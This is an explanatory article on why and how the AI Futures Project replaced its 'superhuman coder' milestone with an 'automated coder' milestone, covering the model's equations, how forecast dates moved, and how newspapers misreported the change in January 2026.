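# The AI Futures Project's change of milestone from "superhuman coder" to "automated coder"

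## What each milestone requires

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published estimates of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder" (SC), meaning AI programmers that together do many hundreds of times the work of the company's human engineers. On 31 December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model and made a weaker milestone its main one. This was the "automated coder" (AC), which only needs to replace those engineers. Both terms refer to the full automation of coding, but their forecast dates are not interchangeable.

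### The scenario behind the milestones

The AI Futures Project is a small group funded by charitable donations and grants. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story that follows a fictional company called OpenBrain from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025 to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. The story is meant as a prediction, not as advice, and separate supplements contain the calculations behind it.

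*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the scenario's events as a "takeoff" from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. One of the scenario's supplements, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), gives the reasoning. It divides the work of improving AI software into choosing experiments and carrying them out, which means writing the code, running it and watching the run. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to take over the second part earlier, since there is plenty of code to train on and a program is easier to check than a research plan. From then on the company improves its AI faster, and the better AI speeds up the next round. This doesn't have to wait for factories, because a better algorithm goes into use almost at once, while a better chip takes a long time to produce in quantity. The group therefore measures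 takeoff from the coding milestone. An easier milestone makes the measured takeoff start earlier and last longer, even if nothing else in the forecast changes.

The work left for humans at that stage mostly requires "research taste", the group's name for skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Kokotajlo and Lifland think people differ greatly in this skill. They asked eight current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, and the choice of experiments alone accounted for a factor of about 3.25.

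The forecasts also rest on two measures of AI capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that an AI completes at a stated rate of success. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that the model succeeded, on average, in 80% of its attempts at tasks that take people 15 minutes. The December model tracks capability by "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A company that doubles the first and triples the second has six times as much effective compute. The December model used the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, as one of the model's builders explained in the comments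 under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum edition of the announcement.

### Four kinds of date

The AI Futures Project attaches four kinds of date to a milestone. It explained them in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a reply to several newspapers that had compared an old figure of one kind with a new figure of another and reported the difference as a change of mind.

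The mode is the single most likely year. For the scenario's authors this was 2027, though their medians were somewhat later. The median is normally later than the mode in forecasts of this type because a milestone cannot arrive before today but may arrive decades late, which gives the distribution a long right tail.

The simulation median is the date by which half of many runs of the model have reached the milestone. Each run uses parameter values drawn at random from the ranges a forecaster finds plausible. The median-parameter date comes from a single run with every parameter at its median, and the two dates can differ. Suppose two delays must pass, one after the other, before a milestone is reached, and each has a median of six months and a small chance of lasting years. With both at their medians, the wait is twelve months. In the simulations, one delay or the other often runs long, while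 a short delay can shorten the wait by at most six months, so more than half the runs take over a year.

The all-things-considered forecast is a person's own view after they adjust the model's output for factors it leaves out. Eli Lifland added about a year and a half to his December output for AC, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and shortages of training data. The model's output also depends on the forecaster, because each one supplies his own parameters. The project's website showed results from Lifland's parameters by default, and the newspapers wrongly credited those results to Daniel Kokotajlo. Since August 2026, all of the group's forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

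### The superhuman coder of April 2025

Lifland and Jurkovic defined SC by what a company could run, whether or not it chooses to. Using 5% of its compute budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must complete coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed is measured by the time taken to finish a task, regardless of how fast the AI "thinks" or types.

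The agents must also be able to do the coding in every human researcher's area of expertise, so a system that writes excellent training code but can't handle the coding in one of the company's specialties does not qualify. The definition covers only coding tasks, which include implementing experiments but not devising or prioritizing them. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first SC would have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but they did not make this part of the definition.

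An AI must meet all these conditions together, so the computing power it needs matters as much as its skill. An AI that equalled the best engineer in every field would not qualify if running its 30-fold workforce used half the company's computing power.

The wording varied slightly even in April. In the takeoff supplement, Kokotajlo and Lifland set the number of agents at 30 times the company's human "researchers", not its research engineers, and the two headcounts may differ. In December the group restated SC as an AI that is as productive by itself as a company would be if its coders were all as competent as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and existed in 30 copies each. This version keeps the same multipliers but measures the output of the whole workforce, whereas the original set a speed for the average agent.

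### The automated coder of December 2025

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an automated coder (AC) as an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding and so replace its entire coding staff. A footnote describes a test in which the company receives the AI in the present day, loses all its human coders, and may use 5% of its compute to run the AI. The AI is an AC if work then goes as fast as it would with the human coders and no AI at all.

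The automated coder definition no longer fixes the number of agents or the speed of each one, and it no longer uses the best engineer as the standard. Only the agents' total output matters, so ten very fast agents could qualify, as could ten thousand slow ones if they could divide the work well enough. Another footnote describes the difference from SC as "a weaker efficiency requirement".

The "present day" clause fixes the comparison to the staff, the code and, on a literal reading, the computing budget of about the end of 2025. Without it, the target would change over time, because 5% of a company's compute is a larger amount every year.

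The group eased the next milestone in the same way. In April, a "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR), the AI that makes human researchers unnecessary, had to do the best researcher's job 30 times as fast and in 30 times as many copies. From December, it had to match the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher, using 1% of the company's compute, and also pass the AC test.

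### A company with 100 engineers

Take a company with 100 research engineers, all of whom code.

| | Superhuman coder | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| Compute allowed | 5% | 5% |
| Number of agents | 3,000 | any |
| Speed of each agent | 30 times the best engineer's | any |
| Coding labour in total | 900 times the team's, before any gain in quality | equal to the team's |

The 900 is headcount times speed, since 3,000 agents at 30 times human speed do the work of 90,000 engineers. The true multiple is higher, because the agents' speed is measured against the company's best engineer and most of the hundred are not that good. A company with an SC could therefore do the work of its original hundred engineers with about 0.006% of its compute, while an AC may use the full 5% for the same work.

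Nine hundred times the coding labour produces much less than 900 times the research progress, for two reasons. One is that large teams are hard to use. In the December model, a team has to be roughly 100 times as large to write code 10 times as fast. By that rule, having 30 times as many agents speeds up coding by a factor of about 5.5, and if each agent also works 30 times as fast, the total speed-up is about 160. In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had used rough judgement to reach a similar figure, about 100.

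The larger loss comes after the code is written, because experiments still take time to run on a limited stock of chips, and people still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next. If coding took up half of a research cycle, making it instantaneous would only double the pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a company could do better by reorganising itself around fast coding. A team that codes slowly leaves its chips idle, so companies spread their computing power over several teams. A team with an SC can launch the next experiment almost as soon as the last one ends, which makes it worthwhile to give the most important project all the computing power for a while. They estimated this gain at 1.5 to 3 times. They added smaller gains from shrinking experiments, catching bugs before a run wastes computing time, and testing more in each run, then lowered the estimate because copies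 of one AI share the same blind spots. The product was 5.8, which they rounded to 5 and called a guess. Nearly all of SC's 900-fold advantage over AC is therefore labour that the rest of the research process cannot use.

AC is still a demanding standard. "Entire coding staff" means every kind of coding task, including the rare and awkward ones, and the model's arithmetic shows how much hangs on these. A reader who had gone through the model with its builders set out the main equations in the comments under the announcement. Coding is a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1, and total coding labour L depends on the labour Gᵢ, human and AI together, that goes into each task i:

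L = (∫₀¹ Gᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

The negative exponent means that a surplus on one task makes up poorly for a shortage on another. Suppose an AI supplies unlimited labour on 95% of the tasks and can do nothing on the other 5%. The hundred engineers move to that 5%, where each task now gets 20 times as much of their labour as before, and the formula gives about 89 times the original coding labour. Without the engineers, Gᵢ is zero on those tasks, so L is zero too. An AI could therefore multiply a team's coding labour by that much and still not be an automated coder. The figure is only an illustration, since one of the builders called this way of modelling automation standard in economics but "not necessarily good". The gap between helping a team and replacing it does not depend on the exact exponent.

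An automated coder (AC) would far more than double the output of a team that kept its engineers, because an AI that can barely manage the hardest tasks is well ahead of people on the easy ones. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that in the median case of their full model, AI speeds up a company's coders by a factor of 32 when AC arrives. Kokotajlo's own estimate is 20.

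The AC milestone also has a cost requirement. Another commenter on the December announcement imagined a world that achieves the automated coder in 2031 but can't afford to deploy it until 2035. Lifland replied that AC "has efficiency definitions built in", so in that world AC arrives in 2035, and what exists in 2031 is a very expensive replication of its abilities. He added that once AI can do something at great expense, the cost usually falls very quickly. This helps to explain why he later described SC as only "somewhat stronger" than AC, even though they differ by a factor of 900. The description makes sense if he meant how much further AI must advance to get from AC to SC, rather than how much more code it would then produce.

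### Where the automated coder's bar is unclear

The test removes "all human coders", but it is unclear who counts as a coder at an AI company. The narrowest reading covers people whose whole job is to write software. A wider one covers everyone who contributes to the company's engineering other than as a manager. Many researchers also write code for part of the week. Removing them would also remove their research taste, and the AI would have to make up for that loss even though the definition was meant to leave research taste out. Keeping them would make the test easier, because they could specify the work, check the results and fix the AI's mistakes. The wider reading, with researchers staying on but no longer coding, seems closest to the intention, since coding and research taste are separate skills in the model.

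The AI has to match human coders who use no AI, not the mixed teams of humans and AI that companies employ today. Matching a mixed team would be much harder, because it would mean that the humans added nothing. A company with an automated coder could therefore still be right to keep its engineers.

In 2026 the group adopted a plainer definition. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes AC as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, and the group used almost the same sentence in August. The choice is still between AI alone and humans alone, but the 5% limit is gone. A company that needed 15% of its compute to replace its hundred engineers would fail the test in the footnote, yet its managers might still prefer the AI, particularly once they counted the salaries saved. Managers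 might also keep engineers for reasons unrelated to speed, such as wanting someone to answer for mistakes, in which case the plainer definition would be harder to meet than the footnote's.

The plain wording isn't tied to a fixed date either. It depends on what a company would prefer at the time, which changes as AI writes more of the code. Engineers who had to take over a large AI-written program without AI help could well be slower than they were in 2025 with their own code. Giving up AI would then hurt the company more each year, even if the AI did not improve. The footnote is better for comparisons with SC because it keeps the same 5% budget and its standard does not change over time.

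SAR now has a similar definition, but it compares AI with the best human researchers in the world, whereas the automated coder only has to beat the staff a company already has. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places SAR roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of those top human researchers without AI.

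## Why the group changed the milestone

The AI Futures Project has said very little about why it changed the milestone. It announced the switch in a footnote to its post of 31 December 2025, where it noted that AC has a weaker efficiency requirement than SC but didn't explain why it preferred AC. Early in 2026 a reader asked how far Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was from being a superhuman coder. The person who replied gave a forecast for AC instead, because "it seems a more appropriate milestone", but didn't explain what it was more appropriate for. This was almost certainly Kokotajlo, since the reply linked to his forecast as "my answer".

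Lifland came closest to explaining the change more fully in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview recorded in 2026. He mentioned "various reasons" for it but listed none, then explained what an automated coder is. The January clarification and the August update give no reasons either.

### AC's place in the new model

The design of the December model suggests a better explanation. It is an inference, since the group has never offered it as the reason.

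The AI Futures Project divides its model into three stages. Stage 1 ends when the automated coder (AC) arrives. Stage 2 runs from AC to SAR, the AI that makes human researchers unnecessary. In Stage 3, AI keeps improving itself until it nears the limits of intelligence. The same equations apply throughout, but the group treats AC and SAR as natural boundaries because the factors that drive progress change at those points.

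The main task in Stage 1 is to find the level of effective compute at which AC arrives. The builders worked out how METR's time horizon has grown with effective compute, then extended that trend to the horizon they thought an automated coder would need. A second, S-shaped curve gives the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The builders fixed this curve at two points. Today it has to match their estimate of how much AI already helps coders, and at AC it has to equal 100%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the curve's ceiling is above 100% because a curve with a ceiling of exactly 100% would approach full automation without ever reaching it, and people would always be better than AI at some important coding tasks.

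In the method the group has preferred since August 2026, the forecaster estimates how fast AI's help to coders is growing, and the level for the automated coder milestone is an output of that curve rather than an input. In both methods, this milestone is the point where AI can do every coding task. The superhuman coder milestone has no comparable place in the model.

After AC, the time horizon keeps rising but no longer affects the results. AI coding also keeps getting cheaper and faster. In the model, once AI can do a task, the labour that a given amount of compute provides grows smoothly as a power of effective compute. Total coding labour therefore passes SC's level at some date, which the group calculated to compare the new model with the old one. The equations don't change on that date, so the model doesn't need a separate threshold for speed and cost.

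The main driver after AC is research taste. Stage 2 goes faster if full coding automation gives research a large boost, if the AI already has good taste when AC arrives, or if its taste improves quickly. More coding labour helps less and less, because a company has only so much computing power for experiments. The reader who wrote out the model's equations under the announcement gave this one for X, the rate at which a company gets through experiments:

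X = (αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.155

C is the computing power available for experiments and L is the speed of coding, both measured relative to today's, so X is 1 today. When ρ is negative, X can't rise above α^(1/ρ) while C stays at today's level, even if coding becomes instantaneous. Lifland told AXRP that he thought unlimited coding labour would speed up research about 15 times, which makes α about 0.66.

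An SC speeds up coding roughly 160 times by the model's rule for large teams. In the equation, that speedup makes experiments go about 3.8 times as fast. Doubling that rate again would require coding to become more than 100 times faster still. Research taste multiplies X directly, so doubling taste doubles the research done. The exact figures depend on Lifland's very uncertain figure of 15, but any negative exponent gives a curve that flattens out. The curve's slope is much the same just before SC as just after it.

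### What SC did in the April forecasts

In April 2025 the group had a practical use for SC's multipliers. As Lifland described it to AXRP, the old takeoff model gave each milestone a speedup, meaning how much faster research would go with that AI than with humans alone. The forecasters also estimated how long humans alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, and divided that time by the speedup. In the example he gave from memory, SC makes research five times as fast and humans alone would take three years to get from SC to SAR, so the gap takes three-fifths of a year.

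That method requires a specific speed-up at the first milestone, which is easier to estimate for SC, with its fixed multipliers, than for an AI that is merely good enough to replace the staff.

The April timelines model also used the speed-up at SC to calculate how much AI would speed up research before then. Lifland and Jurkovic gave an example in which AI already makes research 1.1 times as fast and an SC would make it 8.5 times as fast. They intended the speed-up halfway to SC to be 1.87. The December model doesn't need such an endpoint because it calculates AI's effect on research at every moment from the available coding labour and research taste.

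SC's multipliers also gave the April forecasters more to predict. Their more detailed method, benchmarks and gaps, started with the date on which AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of realistic AI research tasks. It then added the time needed to close a series of gaps between those tasks and real work at an AI company. The AI had to learn to handle longer tasks and bigger codebases, work without ready-made tests, manage several connected projects and do the company's own specialised work. For all of these, it only had to match human cost and speed. The next gap was reaching the numbers and speed that SC requires.

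Lifland gave a median of 6.9 months for this cost-and-speed gap, with an 80% interval of 1 to 48 months. Jurkovic's median was 6 months, with an interval of 1 to 36. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a combined estimate of 13.5 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 36. All these estimates assume progress at the 2024 pace, so the gap would take less calendar time if AI had sped up research by then. Lifland's medians for all the gaps add up to 42.5 months, and cost and speed account for about a sixth of that.

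The other method, time horizon extension, was simpler. It extended METR's trend to the horizon an SC would need, then added a single adjustment for cost and speed, with a median of 4 months and an 80% interval of 0.5 to 30 months. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a smaller figure here because the AIs in METR's tests were already, on average, about 5 times as fast as people and perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper.

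These medians were less precise than they look. Lifland's 6.9 is the geometric mean of 1 and 48, the ends of his interval. He had looked at how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance was falling, and the rates he found implied that a 30-fold drop would take anywhere from about four months to a year and a half. He then widened the range to account for other uncertainties. Jurkovic's best guess was that the first AI with an SC's abilities would need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper just to cost less per hour than an engineer. He also thought it plausible that developers would keep running costs low all along, in which case there might be almost no gap.

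In December 2025 the group added a correction to the April forecast. Lifland had treated the problem as one of speed and cost, but he should have estimated how long it would take to reach the required speed and number of copies. By the group's rule for large teams, an agent that works 30 times as fast is worth 900 agents at normal speed. Thirty such agents for each engineer are therefore worth 27,000 at normal speed, rather than the 900 given by multiplying headcount by speed. With this correction, the price data implied 1.9 years and the RE-Bench data 0.7 years, both longer than his original estimate of 6.9 months.

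A forecast of AC avoids most of this problem. Cost still matters to AC, but forecasters can date the milestone without estimating how long the further 27,000-fold increase will take. That uncertainty instead affects the forecast for the period after AC, when errors about coding speed matter less because experiments limit progress more than coding does.

AC was also less new than its name suggests. In April, Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that an SC, leaving speed and cost aside, had to "do as good of a job as" all of a company's human programmers combined, which is close to the definition of AC. The benchmarks-and-gaps method also included almost the same stage, unnamed, just before the cost-and-speed gap. The match isn't exact because the method added time at the end, 5.5 months in Lifland's estimate, for gaps that nobody had thought of. Some of those gaps would have to close before an AI could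 replace a whole coding staff.

### The same change to SAR

The AI Futures Project also dropped the multipliers from SAR, and in doing so separated research taste from coding. In April, both had been part of the best researcher's job. Each now has its own test and its own compute limit. The limit is 5% for coding and 1% for taste, because companies currently use more human labour for coding than for thinking up and choosing experiments.

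The next milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, must be better than the company's top researcher by twice the gap between the top researcher and the median one. It has the same compute limits as SAR, and its definition doesn't specify a speed or a number of copies.

The group rewrote SAR as well as SC, which makes the modelling explanation more likely. If it had only decided that SC was too hard a test of coding, it would have had no reason to change SAR. Removing the multipliers from both fits a model that calculates the amount of AI labour continuously and uses milestones to mark what AI can do within a fixed budget.

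The post compared the two models on SC, the old milestone, and reported that the new model put SC several years later than the old model did. This is evidence against a less flattering explanation for the change, that the group switched to an easier milestone so that its forecasts would seem to have slipped less.

### The case for each milestone

The best argument for the automated coder (AC) milestone is that it marks the point at which a company can do without human coders.

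AC is also easier to understand. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and worked at METR when he interviewed Lifland, at first thought SC meant an AI so limited that a company would need 30 times as many agents as engineers, running 30 times as fast, just to equal its existing staff. On that reading AC is the harder milestone, and he said so. Lifland had to go through the comparison again to make clear that the multipliers applied to the human workforce the AI has to match. Since Filan misread the definition even after preparing a long interview on the subject, newspaper readers probably misread it too.

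The superhuman coder milestone is more useful to anyone who mainly wants to know when AI will greatly accelerate research, because its definition guarantees a huge surplus of coding labour. With the automated coder milestone, the size of the gain has to be estimated. This difference mattered more in April than it does now, because the new model can predict when research will go, say, five times as fast without needing a named milestone for that speed.

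The other argument for SC is continuity. *AI 2027* is written in terms of SC, and the first public forecasts accompanying it, including some by people outside the group, are dates for SC. FutureSearch's forecasters gave a median of 2033, which isn't directly comparable with a later forecast for AC. The group could have kept the record continuous by publishing an SC date next to the AC date in every update. By November 2026 the focus had moved again, and Lifland and colleagues built their forecast mainly around SAR.

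## Comparing the forecasts before and after

A fair comparison uses the same forecaster, milestone and kind of date (such as the median or mode) before and after. Changing any of these can move the date by years even if nobody has changed their mind. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for an automated coder were about two and a half years apart. The mode and median of a single forecast can differ by as much. When Lifland revised one of his models in May 2025, its median for a superhuman coder was March 2030, but its most likely years were still 2027 and 2028.

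### The forecasts of April to December 2025

In the table, "own view" means an all-things-considered forecast, and the model dates are simulation medians. The SC model dates come from Lifland and Jurkovic. Lifland's AC dates come from the AI Futures Project's December announcement.

| Published | Milestone | Forecaster | Source of the date | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | Lifland | time horizon extension | August 2027 | October 2025 to 2039 |
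| April 2025 | SC | Lifland | benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | December 2025 to after 2050 |
| April 2025 | SC | Lifland | own view | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| April 2025 | SC | Kokotajlo | own view | 2028 | |
| May 2025 | SC | Lifland | time horizon extension, revised | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
| May 2025 | SC | Lifland | benchmarks and gaps, revised | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |
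| December 2025 | AC | Lifland | AI Futures Model | late 2030 | upper end 2062 |
| December 2025 | AC | Lifland | own view | mid-2032 | mid-2027 to 2085 |
| December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo | own view | late 2029 | |

Both of Jurkovic's April models had medians in 2027, and his own forecast was 2028. The December announcement includes forecasts only from Lifland and Kokotajlo, so it has none to compare with his.

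Kokotajlo's December forecast differs between editions of the announcement. On the group's blog, he kept the median that the model gave with his parameters and only widened the range around it. In the forum edition, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he moved all his dates a year later, to 2030 for AC and 2031 for SAR. The table uses late 2029 because Kokotajlo and colleagues gave that as his earlier median when they updated their forecasts in April 2026.

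The April 2026 post also gives Lifland's previous median as early 2032 rather than mid-2032, probably because it starts from a newer forecast. Its charts link to versions labelled 26 January 2026. Lifland seems to have adjusted his numbers during January, though the group didn't say what he changed. Measuring his later move from mid-2032 would overstate it by a few months.

Between April and December, Lifland's own median moved from 2030 to mid-2032 and Kokotajlo's from 2028 to late 2029, but the December forecasts are for automated coder, the easier milestone. Their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are a better guide to how far their views moved, because that milestone stayed the same. By the group's definition, an AGI equals or beats the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's AGI median moved from 2031 to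 January 2035 and Kokotajlo's from 2028 to December 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's January clarification.

Most of this movement came before the group published the new model. Kokotajlo's forecast was already at the end of 2029 by August. Lifland moved his to 2033 in July, after corrections to the old model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and then to 2035 in November, after seeing intermediate results from the new model.

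### From SC in April to AC in December

For Lifland's parameters, the effect of the new model can be separated from the effect of the new milestone.

The first comparison keeps SC as the milestone and changes only the model. With every numerical parameter at its median, the old time horizon extension model gave two dates for SC, because the forecasters had put probabilities on two patterns of time horizon growth and a choice between patterns has no median. The date was September 2028 if every doubling of the time horizon takes equally long, and January 2027 if growth is "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

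The forecast depends heavily on whether the time horizon doubles at a constant rate or each doubling is shorter than the last. Lifland's April medians required the horizon to grow from 15 minutes to ten years of working time, which is about 16 doublings. These take about 73 months if each lasts 4.5 months, or about 37 months if the first lasts 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before. Both figures leave out any help from AI.

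With median parameters, the new model gives December 2031 for the superhuman coder (SC). That is 3.25 years later than the old model's date with steady doublings and almost five years later than its date with superexponential growth. The AI Futures Project focuses on the larger difference because the new model's median setting is also superexponential.

Under the new model, Lifland's date for AC is late 2030, about a year before the December 2031 date for SC. This gap doesn't reflect only the change of milestone, because the AC date is a simulation median and the SC date is a median-parameter date. The announcement gives no median-parameter date for AC.

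Comments under the AI Futures Project's post give some indirect evidence of the median-parameter date for AC. Two readers there took the new AC date to be 2031. When the announcement came out, the project's website showed median-parameter dates for Lifland's parameters by default. If the readers got 2031 from the website, AC comes at most eleven months before SC.

The gap appears larger in the simulation medians. The group put the new model's SC median five years after the old model's, which was August 2027. The new SC median therefore falls around the second half of 2032, one and a half to two years after the AC median of late 2030.

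On either measure, automated coder (AC) arrives earlier than superhuman coder (SC) in the same model. The switch to AC therefore made the forecasts appear to lengthen less than they had, and it caused none of the lengthening. The new simulation median for AC is a little over three years later than the old one for SC, while the median for SC itself moved back by about five years.

On 8 January 2026, the group corrected an error in the superhuman coder (SC) comparison. It wrote that the correction moved the new model's SC dates "back slightly" and made takeoff from SC a bit slower. "Back" probably means earlier here, because an earlier SC leaves more time before superintelligence. Another passage in the announcement still gives 2032 for SC, which may be the uncorrected date or December 2031 rounded up.

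### Where the five years came from

The group attributes about two of the five years to AI having less effect on research before SC arrives. One cause is that the April model had ignored diminishing returns. It assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In the new model, progress gets harder as software gets better. The reader who set out the model's equations under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gave this one for software efficiency, S:

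dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

Software efficiency, S, grows at a proportional rate of R/S^β, where R is research effort and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Doubling R doubles this rate at first, but the faster rise in S then pulls it back down. If β is 1 and research effort is otherwise growing steadily, the rate falls back towards its old level as software approaches twice the efficiency it would have had without the doubling. Doubling research effort therefore brings a large one-off gain in efficiency but no permanent increase in its growth rate.

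Lifland had already made a similar correction in May 2025, after feedback from Peter Johnson. It made the median for SC 13 months later in the time horizon model and 8 months later in the benchmarks and gaps model. Together, his May changes added 18 months in the first model and 15 in the second. The December comparison starts from the April version, so about a year and a half of the lengthening it shows had already appeared in the May revision.

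The other cause is that the April model overestimated how much AI would speed up research on the way to SC. Half of this overestimate was a programming error. The model had to fill in the speedup between the present and SC, and Lifland and Jurkovic intended it to do so by growing only the part that AI adds, which is the multiplier minus 1. In their example of a rise from 1.1 to 8.5, the halfway value should have been

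(1.1 − 1) × ((8.5 − 1)/(1.1 − 1))^0.5 + 1 = 1.87

The code neither subtracted the 1 nor added it back, so it calculated

1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^0.5 = 3.06

Halfway to SC, AI should have sped up research by 87%, but the code used 206%. A quarter of the way there, it used 83% instead of 29%. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed the bug in December 2025 and estimated that it shifted the SC median by about nine months. The other half of the overestimate came from the method itself, which even without the bug gave AIs short of SC more influence on research than the new model does.

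Experiment compute accounts for about another year of the difference. The April model treated labour as the only input to software progress, so extra AI labour could speed up research without more chips to run experiments on. Projections of slower growth in the leading company's computing power and workforce account for a further year.

The remaining year comes from new parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons. About 0.6 years of it is due to time horizons at the 80% success rate growing more slowly than Lifland's April medians implied. The group noted that this excludes a strong result by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025, at the 50% success rate.

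So only about seven months of the five years clearly come from AI progress falling short of the April forecast. Most of the rest comes from changes to the model, which the group wrote had moved its views more than new evidence had. This is a good reason to distrust precise dates from either model. Lifland had allowed for such mistakes in April, when he put his own median for SC at 2030, later than the benchmarks-and-gaps model's December 2028. In December he wrote that 2030 now looked "more right".

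### Takeoff before and after

Takeoff forecasts need the same treatment, because the December figures start from AC and the April ones from SC.

Lifland's model gives a 26% chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of the automated coder (AC) milestone and a 43% chance within three years. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%. The reader's summary in the forum gives a median of five years in Lifland's model, two years in his own view and one and a half in Kokotajlo's. Lifland expects a faster takeoff than his model does mainly because the model leaves out automation in chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thinks that companies with plenty of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

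To compare the new model with the old one, the AI Futures Project measured takeoff in both from superhuman coder (SC). The new median is still longer, but the new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old median, compared with 50% by definition in the old model. This change is much smaller than comparing the old takeoff with a five-year median measured from automated coder (AC) would suggest.

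The new model forecasts slower progress mainly because it uses a different estimate of how quickly AI improves its own research. In the old model, each doubling of AI's effect on the pace of research took about two-thirds as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, infinitely many would fit into about three years. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving.

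The 20% follows from two parameters, 0.248 for how fast taste improves with effective compute and 0.315 for β:

2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

With these values, AI's research taste doubles each time effective compute grows about 16-fold. If all of that growth comes from better software, further improvement becomes about 2.4 times as hard. Research is then only twice as productive, so the next doubling takes 1.2 times as long.

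The model's actual takeoffs are faster than this, because companies keep adding chips and AI coding keeps improving. The parameters are also very uncertain. When only taste improves, the doublings get faster in 38% of Lifland's simulations (a separate result from the 38% above). In 17%, they speed up at least as sharply as in the old model. Among the simulations that reach SC in 2027, that figure is 35%, partly because some parameters strengthen AI's effect on research both before and after SC. An early SC would therefore be a reason to expect a takeoff faster than the overall median.

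### The newspaper reports of January 2026

In January 2026 several newspapers reported the new forecasts as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which the Guardian also ran, said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline". It put autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence in 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* also gave 2034 and described "about a three-year delay".

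The two dates in this comparison differ in forecaster, kind of date and milestone. The 2027 date was the scenario authors' most likely year for a superhuman coder. The early 2030s date was a median-parameter date for an automated coder, calculated with Lifland's parameters but attributed to Kokotajlo. Using Lifland's forecast instead of Kokotajlo's made the delay look longer, as did using a median-parameter date, which falls later than a most likely year, while the change of milestone made the delay look shorter.

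Kokotajlo's published medians are 2028 for SC and late 2029 for AC, a delay of one to two years even though AC is the easier milestone. When a reader described the shift as 2027 to 2031, one of the authors, evidently Kokotajlo, replied under the AI Futures Project's post that for him it was "more like from 2027 to 2029". This was imprecise, since his April median for SC had been 2028.

Both articles also quoted a post in which Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. He wrote it in November, before the new model came out, but The Independent presented it as his explanation of the December revision. Slower progress explains only a small part of the five years.

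The AI Futures Project published a clarification in reply on 27 January. It accused the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror of implying that the group had been confident of a 2027 arrival. This seems harsh on the Guardian, since the version of its article in the Irish Examiner calls 2027 a "most likely" guess and mentions that some of the team had longer timelines.

The group's complaints about mixed kinds of date and the wrong forecaster are more convincing. It made both complaints against the Guardian, The Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror. The Washington Post had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. The group accepted that it had not reported its old medians or new modes very prominently, and it changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's parameters. It had written to each publication, and the only one that replied denied any error.

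The AI Futures Project's list of errors leaves out the change of milestone and the three-year delay reported in The Independent. The three-year figure probably came from the group itself, because a reader commenting on the group's announcement quoted it as giving "~3 years longer" to full coding automation. The current text gives three to five years longer.

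## Estimating and recognising the arrival of an automated coder

No benchmark tests whether an AI company could do without its coders. To forecast when an automated coder (AC) will arrive, the AI Futures Project has to pick something measurable, guess what value would correspond to AC, and extend the trend to that value. In December 2025 it used METR's time horizon. In August 2026 it added two alternatives, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift, which is how much AI assistance multiplies the output of a company's software engineers.

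### The time horizon an automated coder needs

These are the forecasters' median estimates of the 80% time horizon, measured on METR's tasks, that each milestone requires. The 2025 forecast counted a year as 2,000 hours of work.

| Published | Milestone | Forecaster | Horizon required |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | Lifland | 10 years |
| April 2025 | SC | Jurkovic | 1.5 months |
| December 2025 | AC | Lifland | about 125 years |
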